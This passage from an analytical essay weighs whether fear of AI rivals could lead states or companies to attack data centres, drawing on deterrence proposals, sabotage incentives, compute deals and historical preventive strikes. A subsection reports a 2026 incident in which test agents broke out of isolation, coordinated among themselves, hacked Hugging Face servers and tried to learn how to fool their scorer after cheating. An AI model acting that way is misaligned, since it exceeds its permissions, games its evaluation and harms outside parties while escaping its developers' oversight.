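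Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They think MAIM makes this less likely by giving countries steps short of war and chances to talk. *Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence could give researchers time to make AI safer, which could make cooperation more valuable. But MAIM would work only if governments already believed in it, and a government that did not understand the threat could set off a crisis by accident.

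### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would collect good intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its society harder to hurt by protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing essential services to keep working during a disruption.

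The proposal rests on a different forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, reaching some fields years before others, so no country would suddenly become able to dominate the rest. The main dangers would be separate accidents and misuses, such as an engineered disease or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

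Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He also accepts that leaders could become much more aggressive if they saw a single threshold ahead. Resilience would still be useful then, but it would not reassure a government that expected to be at its rival's mercy within months. The choice between MAIM and Mazarr's plan therefore depends largely on how fast AI will improve near the end, which nobody knows.

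The "AGI Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller relies less on what China agrees to. Its name recalls nuclear forces that can ride out an attack, so their commanders need not fire at the first alarm. The United States would prepare to withstand attacks on its AI industry and to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever developed AGI first. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race and leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

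This could make the United States less likely to attack in desperation, but it would do less to calm a frightened rival. In 1941 the United States was already resilient in the most important sense, because its shipyards could replace whatever Japan sank. Japan's leaders knew this and attacked anyway. Resilience is therefore likely to work best alongside the promises of restraint that Mazarr wants, which would make a rival less afraid to wait.

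### Covert sabotage

Japan had no secret way to seize the Dutch East Indies or disable a fleet, but a government worried about a rival's AI could secretly sabotage it, and would probably try that before attacking openly. Delaney thinks cyberattacks are the most likely of the actions he considers, followed by untraceable physical sabotage. He thinks missile strikes are much less likely, and nuclear strikes the least likely. Governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, and intelligence agencies would need little extra permission to prepare them.

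Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, and a small attack gives the victim less reason to respond harshly. Suppose an attack has a chance w of working and would then bring a benefit b. The victim has a chance a of identifying the attacker, and would then do it harm h. If a failed attack otherwise costs almost nothing, the attacker gains on average when

wb > ah

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b, the value of a successful attack, is 1. An open strike has a 60 percent chance of working, but the victim is certain to know who was responsible and retaliates with harm worth 2. On average, the attacker gains 0.6 and loses 2. Sabotage has only a 20 percent chance of working, but it also has only a 25 percent chance of being discovered, and the retaliation would do harm worth 0.5. The attacker then gains 0.2 and loses 0.125 on average, so sabotage is the better choice even though it is less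 likely to work.

Better methods of tracing attacks could deter the sabotage, which would no longer be worthwhile if the chance of discovery rose above 40 percent. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks clearly desirable, partly because it threatens nobody. Most other defences against sabotage are either expensive or likely to make a rival more nervous.

The attacker must also consider the chance that discovery leads to war. If discovery added a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 in a war, h would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, and the expected loss from the sabotage would be about 0.6, three times the gain. Covert action therefore appeals mainly to leaders who are confident they can control what happens afterwards.

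That confidence could be misplaced. AI systems share data centres with businesses and armed forces, so an attack meant to delay one project might look like preparation for war. Wildeford and Delaney also expect AI to become good at imitating another government's methods, which might lead the victim to blame the wrong country. Fearon sees a possible benefit in this confusion, because commanders who cannot tell whether an enemy has tampered with their systems may be less willing to start any complicated operation.

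Secrecy also weakens the case for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But sabotage doesn't warn a developer that blames a software fault for its failed training run, and a developer that can't identify the attacker doesn't know whose line it crossed. To send a clear message, the attacker would have to reveal itself and accept the risk of retaliation that it had tried to avoid.

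The limited record suggests that sabotage would do modest damage. *Against racing to AGI* notes that even in wars between countries with advanced cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect. An AI developer might lose weeks or months and then improve its security. A government that still feared being overtaken would have to repeat the attack against better defences, give up, or try something more violent. Such escalation is probably the most realistic route from an AI rivalry to an open attack on data centres, and leaders could reach that point gradually, rather than through a single decision for war like Japan's.

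## Whether a company could be the attacker

Japan attacked in 1941 as a state with a navy, but the most advanced AI developers are companies. A company may fear being overtaken as much as a government does, and it faces that danger far more often. However, it is much less able to use force and usually has better options than attacking.

### What a company would risk

No AI developer has bombers or missiles, so a company acting alone could attack a rival's data centres only by sabotage, most likely over the internet. It might well have the skills, since developers employ security experts and their best models can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

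Breaking into another company's computers is a crime in the United States and most other countries. Executives who ordered an attack and employees who carried it out could go to prison, and the victim could sue for its losses. Japan's leaders, by contrast, did not face a court until they had lost the war.

The law also makes commitment problems less severe. Unlike two states, two companies in the same country can sign a contract and go to court if one of them breaks it. This works less well between an American company and a Chinese one, since neither would trust the other's courts.

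A company that expects to fall behind can also buy part of its rival, an option Japan did not have with the United States. Google competes with Anthropic but is also one of its investors, so it makes money if Anthropic does well. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's value rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion just over a year later.

Being overtaken would also harm a company less than conquest would harm a country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will be worth 100 if it stays ahead and 50 if a rival overtakes it. Sabotage has a 20 percent chance of keeping it ahead and a 25 percent chance of being discovered, which would bankrupt the company whether or not the sabotage had worked. On average the company would be worth 45 after trying sabotage, so it does better by accepting second place.

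But if the company would be worth only 20 after being overtaken, sabotage would raise its average value to 27. Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so a company close to failure may gain from a reckless gamble. Its executives would still have to consider that they could go to prison even if the company went bankrupt.

### Competitors that share computers and investors

Several leading developers would damage their own business by attacking a competitor's compute. In a funding announcement, Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. It also rents chips in two data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Google develops competing models, and so has SpaceX since it merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 (Alderson 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre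 REIT than a frontier lab*).

SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own model, Grok, because of mismatched chips and delays in the connection to its other data centres, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic now pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay another $920 million a month from October 2026 until June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting compute to these two competitors, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

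If SpaceX wanted to hold Anthropic back, it could stop renting computing power to it. The agreement runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel it, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Musk at first described the deal as short-term and said SpaceX might take the compute back. By July he had promised never to cut Anthropic off, according to iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026).

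Breaking that promise would be the closest thing in business to the oil embargo. But SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year, and Anthropic would still have computing power from Amazon and Google.

Competitors also share investors. Microsoft backs Anthropic and invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Contrary Research. If either developer sabotaged the other, Microsoft would lose money.

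Such investors may not be able to vote against a reckless plan. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, its "strategic business partners" mostly hold shares without votes. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board, and a company the founders own has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Business partners would have more influence as suppliers, because a developer that lost its cloud contracts could not train or run its models.

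### What companies do instead

A company that fears being overtaken can respond in several legal ways:

- It can spend more. Anthropic signed roughly half a trillion dollars' worth of deals for compute in less than a year, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, though mainly because demand for its products had surprised it.
- It can hire a rival's staff, and the rival can sue. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this.
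- It can merge with another company or buy one. After absorbing xAI, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, for $60 billion.
- It can lobby against foreign rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Some companies also copy their rivals' models, which gives them a reason to want those models to keep running. Huxiu reports that xAI spent months training a programming model on the output of Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic cut off its access, xAI's engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary until about mid-May 2026. By then SpaceX had already agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

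SpaceX is probably the best example of what happens to a large developer that falls behind. Eight of xAI's co-founders had left by mid-May, and the team that handles the first stage of training its models had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five. SpaceX responded by renting its spare chips to the companies that were ahead, under two contracts worth about $26 billion a year. Udinmwen reports Musk's warning that renting out compute might become more profitable than developing new AI. That would disappoint an AI developer, but it would hardly make its owners desperate enough to attack a rival.

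### How a company's fear could reach a government

A company could contribute to an attack by persuading its government that a foreign rival was dangerous. An American company losing customers to a Chinese one could describe its commercial problem as a national emergency, and officials, who know less about AI, might find the claim hard to check.

The company would probably want subsidies or tighter chip controls rather than a war, which could destroy its data centres and cut off its supply of chips from Taiwan. But it could not control what officials did once they believed its warning. If they were convinced that a Chinese developer was months away from superintelligence, they might consider the kind of strike that Stokes wants the government to study.

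For a company to get its government to attack a rival, the rival would have to be foreign. An American company that fears another American company can ask the government to regulate its competitor or block a merger, but not to bomb it.

A government could also take control of a company's work. Patell and Guest point out that it can obtain powerful AI without doing so, just as it buys most of its weapons from private contractors. In 2025 the Defense Department made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But Patell and Guest think the government and the developers might become much more closely connected.

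If the government directed a developer's work, most of the limits on a company would no longer apply. The government has armed forces, could protect employees from prosecution at home and could pay for the company's losses. The government's fear of a rival state would then matter more than the company's fear of losing customers. The company's engineers could help plan sabotage, and its data centres would look more like military targets to the rival state.

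Government control might also restrain a reckless company, because officials would have to consider retaliation against the whole country. Government control would therefore make an attack more feasible, but not necessarily more likely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No AI company is publicly known to have deliberately attacked a competitor's compute, although successful sabotage might never become public. The nearest known case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had ordered the attack. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself.

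OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. The agents working on these tasks rarely gave up.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, without access to the wider internet. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging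 Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. Many had already worked out the hidden data by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject the answer. They hoped files at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. But OpenAI's scorer didn't check that record, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

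Some agents recognised that they had no permission to attack an outside company. When one of them hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. According to METR, agents joined partly because they were generally inclined to help one another.

Nothing in this suggests the agents wanted to hold back a competitor. Hugging Face is closer to a supplier than a rival, and OpenAI was one of its customers. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research computers, which would make little sense if they had been trying to help their developer win a race.

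The evidence about the agents' motives is fairly good, because the investigators could read the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their actions. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the findings that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason for joining. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long records, so they left much of the reading to AI systems that often made mistakes. OpenAI also chose the period they studied, and they did not examine how its training had produced this behaviour.

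OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended and calls the incident a "warning shot". A developer's systems can evidently attack another company's computers without anyone ordering it. The agents took data and login details instead of shutting down Hugging Face's computers, but they gained enough control over some of them that an agent with a different goal might have done serious damage.

Such an accident would be more dangerous between companies in rival countries. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July. The two companies then worked together, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI for cooperating, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from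 the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A Chinese developer might not have believed an American company that blamed its own agents. The Chinese government, especially if it already feared American sabotage, might have believed the company even less and could have retaliated for an attack that no American had ordered.

On 23 July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cited the break-in as an example. One provision would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems. That would help only if a developer knew something was wrong. OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

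## Other states that faced decline or embargo

Many governments have feared a rival's growing strength or lost access to vital imports. Pearl Harbor is famous because Japan attacked, but few people remember the governments that waited. Anyone who studies only the attacks will therefore overestimate how often these conditions lead to an attack.

### Why a single attack says little about the odds

Suppose 100 governments fear being overtaken, and five of them attack while the other 95 stay at peace. A historian who looks only at the five wars will find this fear behind each one and may conclude that it usually leads to war. Researchers call this mistake selection on the outcome, because the historian chose cases by how they ended.

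Lindley (2006) estimated in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* that 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. That figure shows how common such wars are, but like Copeland's sample of crises, it leaves out the frightened governments that did not go to war.

### Rivals about to get the bomb

A rival's nuclear weapons programme is probably the best comparison with advanced AI. The threatened government can see a large shift in power coming and may be able to stop it by destroying a few buildings.

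The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American leaders knew the monopoly would end, which gave them the classic motive for preventive war. In an account of post-war American strategy, Gentile writes that the idea of such a war became widespread. But attacking first went against a powerful American ideal, and leaders who favoured doing so were often cryptic about it.

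Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument for attacking after the Soviet test, which was that American superiority would never be greater and that a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy the centres of American industry. *NSC-68* (1950), a secret statement of American strategy, expected the Soviet Union to be capable of a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. It still recommended "means short of war", for practical as well as ideological reasons. According to *NSC-68*, American atomic weapons could make victory possible in a long war, but they were not enough to improve the country's position in the Cold War. A war might also have let the Soviet army overrun Western Europe.

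Waiting was also much easier for the United States than it had been for Japan, because the United States had the world's largest economy, was under no embargo, and could rearm.

American officials examined an attack on China's nuclear programme more closely. Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to trace these plans in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s and wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. In 1963 his administration sought Soviet help, which Nikita Khrushchev refused, and discussed the programme with Taiwan's government. American officials then studied raids by Taiwanese commandos. In December the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack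 instead.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, doubted that a Chinese bomb would matter as much as Kennedy feared. The United States could strike China with nuclear weapons and China could not strike back at American territory, so he expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious. In April 1964 he completed a study of four ways to attack:

- American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
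- Taiwan's air force could not do the job alone, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
- Agents inside China could not attack the sites because the United States had none available.
- A team of 100 Taiwanese commandos could do great damage but could not destroy a whole facility.

Johnson thought an attack would gain perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. He also warned that the United States might not have found all the important sites.

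He was right to worry about this. The CIA expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but China used enriched uranium. Johnson himself believed that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished and might never work, although it had produced its first satisfactory uranium in January 1964. In late August the CIA still expected no test before 1965, but China exploded its bomb on 16 October 1964.

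A month earlier, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers had decided that it was better to allow the test than to launch an "unprovoked unilateral" attack, and he agreed. They were still willing to discuss joint action with the Soviet Union, but its ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. The president was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed the discussion as "talk". Burr and Richelson show that the planning was more serious than that, though it never led to an order to attack.

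An American government worried about Chinese AI would face most of Robert Johnson's problems, and China can now reach American cities with nuclear weapons.

In 1969 the Soviet Union and China fought along their border. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, writes that Soviet leaders seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike. The American government had sought Soviet help for much the same purpose six years earlier, but it now opposed an attack. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met in September, and the crisis eased. China's small nuclear arsenal was one reason for Soviet caution, but even without it the Soviets would have had good reason to fear a land war against China's huge army.

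Several later governments also held back from attacking. Indian leaders repeatedly considered destroying Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved an attack but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear sites. William Perry, then secretary of defence, later said the government had been prepared to risk war. A diplomatic agreement temporarily ended the crisis.

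### The programmes that states attacked

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007. Each country's nuclear programme depended on one main site, so a single raid could cause a long delay. The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Neither Iraq nor Syria went to war with Israel in response to the raids.

Before the Syrian raid, Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. The reactor frightened Israel, a neighbour that had fought Syria several times, much more than it did the United States.

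Iraq kept its nuclear ambitions after the destruction of one site and went on to develop uranium enrichment. American bombers missed some of its facilities in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the United States did not know where they were. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) also classes the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as a preventive attack.

Iran's enemies began with sabotage. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed by experts to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, beginning the wider war in which Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres.

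This history shows that sabotage does not always replace open force. But Iran was an easier target than China or the United States would be. In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park identifies Iran as a state without nuclear weapons in the conflicts of 2025. It was also much weaker than its two attackers combined.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) compiles every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It found that attacks were more likely when leaders thought the other state might use the bomb or become aggressive. Fear of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter leaders from attacking.

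That result is hard to reconcile with India's restraint over Kahuta and Bush's over Syria. The downsides of attacking may influence particular decisions without producing a clear pattern across many cases. More importantly, the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show that leaders would ignore the threat of nuclear retaliation.

### Embargoes that brought no attack

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. They withheld computers, telecommunications equipment, metalworking machinery and other goods with both military and civilian uses. Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that the restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

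The Soviet Union got around CoCom by smuggling, spying and buying through other countries. The Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian firm sold it advanced milling machinery, and Soviet submarines got much quieter propellers. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Soviet Union stayed behind perhaps mainly because its economy was bad at using the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are much better at this, so chip controls should give China less reason to despair of catching up.

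The Soviet Union never attacked a CoCom member over CoCom's export controls. It had its own oil and a large nuclear arsenal, so it could defend itself despite a shortage of Western computers. In this respect, today's chip controls are more like CoCom's than like the 1941 oil embargo.

Far harsher sanctions on Iraq also did not provoke an attack on the countries that backed them. The United Nations banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia the following year, but only after an American-led coalition had begun bombing it. During the remaining years of sanctions, Iraq shot at American and British aircraft over its territory but did not go to war to end the embargo.

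In 2017 the Security Council limited North Korea's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea smuggled in more by transferring oil between ships at sea, and its leader met President Trump in 2018. Neither Iraq nor North Korea could have solved its problem by conquest. Japan's leaders believed that conquest would solve theirs, because the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies were within reach of Japan's navy, which was stronger than its rivals' in the region.

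Embargoes may still encourage aggression against countries other than those imposing them. In his book on the rise of economic sanctions, the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that they hastened aggression in the 1930s. The League of Nations restricted trade with Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The measures left out oil and did not save Ethiopia, but Germany and Japan saw that they might face sanctions too. Both countries tried harder to become self-sufficient, partly by taking territory that had the materials they lacked.

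Both governments already wanted empires, so it is hard to say how much sooner sanctions made them act. But Mulder's argument fits Japan's advance into southern Indochina before the oil embargo. It also gives some support to Copeland's fear of a war over Taiwan's chips.

### How often decline leads to war

Statistical studies support the idea that fear of decline can cause wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a model to estimate how strong each state was expected to become. The better a state's future chances of winning a war, the more likely another state was to start one against it.

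Most declining powers avoid war. In the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identify 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of the largest economies and stayed lower for at least five years. War broke out near the time of the fall in one to four of these cases, or 6 to 22 percent. In 11 to 15 cases, the declining power cut back, for example by spending less on its armed forces or relying more on allies. Six of the 15 that did so later regained their former rank.

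This measure may understate the danger from a sudden military shift. A country can lose its place as the world's third-largest economy without anyone fearing for its survival, and its leaders may not notice until later. Superintelligence would be a much bigger shock if it gave the advantages some people expect.

In *Unfair Fights*, Schub studies shifts in power that governments could foresee, using 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and, separately, 16 shifts between major powers. For two states about as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq, he estimates a 16 percent chance of preventive conflict. If the declining state is as dominant as the United States was over Iraq, the chance is about 21 percentage points higher. A dominant state expects an easy and fairly certain victory, so even a small loss of power can make an attack seem worthwhile.

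Schub considers this good news for the United States and China, since only a large shift should tempt either to attack a rival of similar strength. His argument is less reassuring if AI does produce a large shift. It also does not predict Pearl Harbor, where Japan attacked a country with a far larger economy.

Lindley finds a pattern closer to Japan's. In the preemptive and preventive wars he studied, attackers had on average less than half the power of their targets. However, he includes only wars with more than 1,000 battle casualties, which excludes raids such as Osirak, after which the victim did not fight back. Strong states may be more likely to attempt a limited preventive strike, while weak states that attack tend to end up in a major war. Officials planning a strike on American or Chinese data centres might see it as a raid, but the victim would be able to fight a major war in response.

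### What separates attack from restraint

The table compares 14 situations in which a government had some reason to attack. The embargo column refers to the possible attacker. Some of the other entries, especially those on whether leaders thought war was inevitable, are rough judgments.

| Possible attacker and target | Decline expected | War thought inevitable | Embargo | Target nuclear-armed | Result |
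|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Attack |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Yes | By some | No | No | None |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–50 | Yes | By some | No | Yes | None |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Disputed | No | No | No | None |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes | Unclear | Technology | Yes | Border fighting only |
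| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Feared | No | No | Attack |
| India and Pakistan, 1982–87 | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably not | None |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably not | None |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Yes | Leaders said so | No | No | Attack |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Attack |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Feared | No | No | Attack |
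| Soviet Union and the United States, under CoCom | In technology | Officially not after 1956 | Technology | Yes | None |
| Iraq and the United States, 1990–2003 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | None |
| North Korea and the United States, from 2017 | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | None |

Expected decline appears in nearly every row of the table, so it does not distinguish the situations that led to an attack from those that did not. Embargoes do not distinguish them either, since only one of the five situations with an embargo led to an attack, compared with four of the nine without one.

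The belief that war is inevitable seems to explain attacks better, but the evidence for it is unreliable. Leaders who have attacked have good reason to say that the enemy would have attacked later, while leaders who held back had no need to say so. After the Osirak raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraqi bombs would have brought another Holocaust. Even a government that sees an attack coming may wait. In October 1973 Israel decided not to strike Egypt first because, in RAND's judgment, the political drawbacks outweighed the military advantages.

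Whether the target had nuclear weapons is the best predictor of whether it was attacked. None of the five nuclear-armed targets suffered an attack of the kind in question, while five of the nine others did. Having nuclear weapons predicts restraint much better than lacking them predicts attack, because the United States also did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949 or China before its first nuclear test.

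Five cases is a very small sample. If the true chance of attack in such situations were one in eight, there would still be no attack in any of the five about half the time. In three of the five, the possible attacker was under American-backed trade restrictions and had little hope of gaining anything by attacking the United States. Only the American decision of 1949–50 and the Soviet decision of 1969 closely resemble a choice about whether to stop a nuclear-armed rival from growing stronger.

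Nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from every kind of attack, and leaders have sometimes believed they could attack a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear response. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in October 1973, when Israel probably already had nuclear weapons, though their aim was mainly to regain territory Israel had occupied. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the 1991 war and missed.
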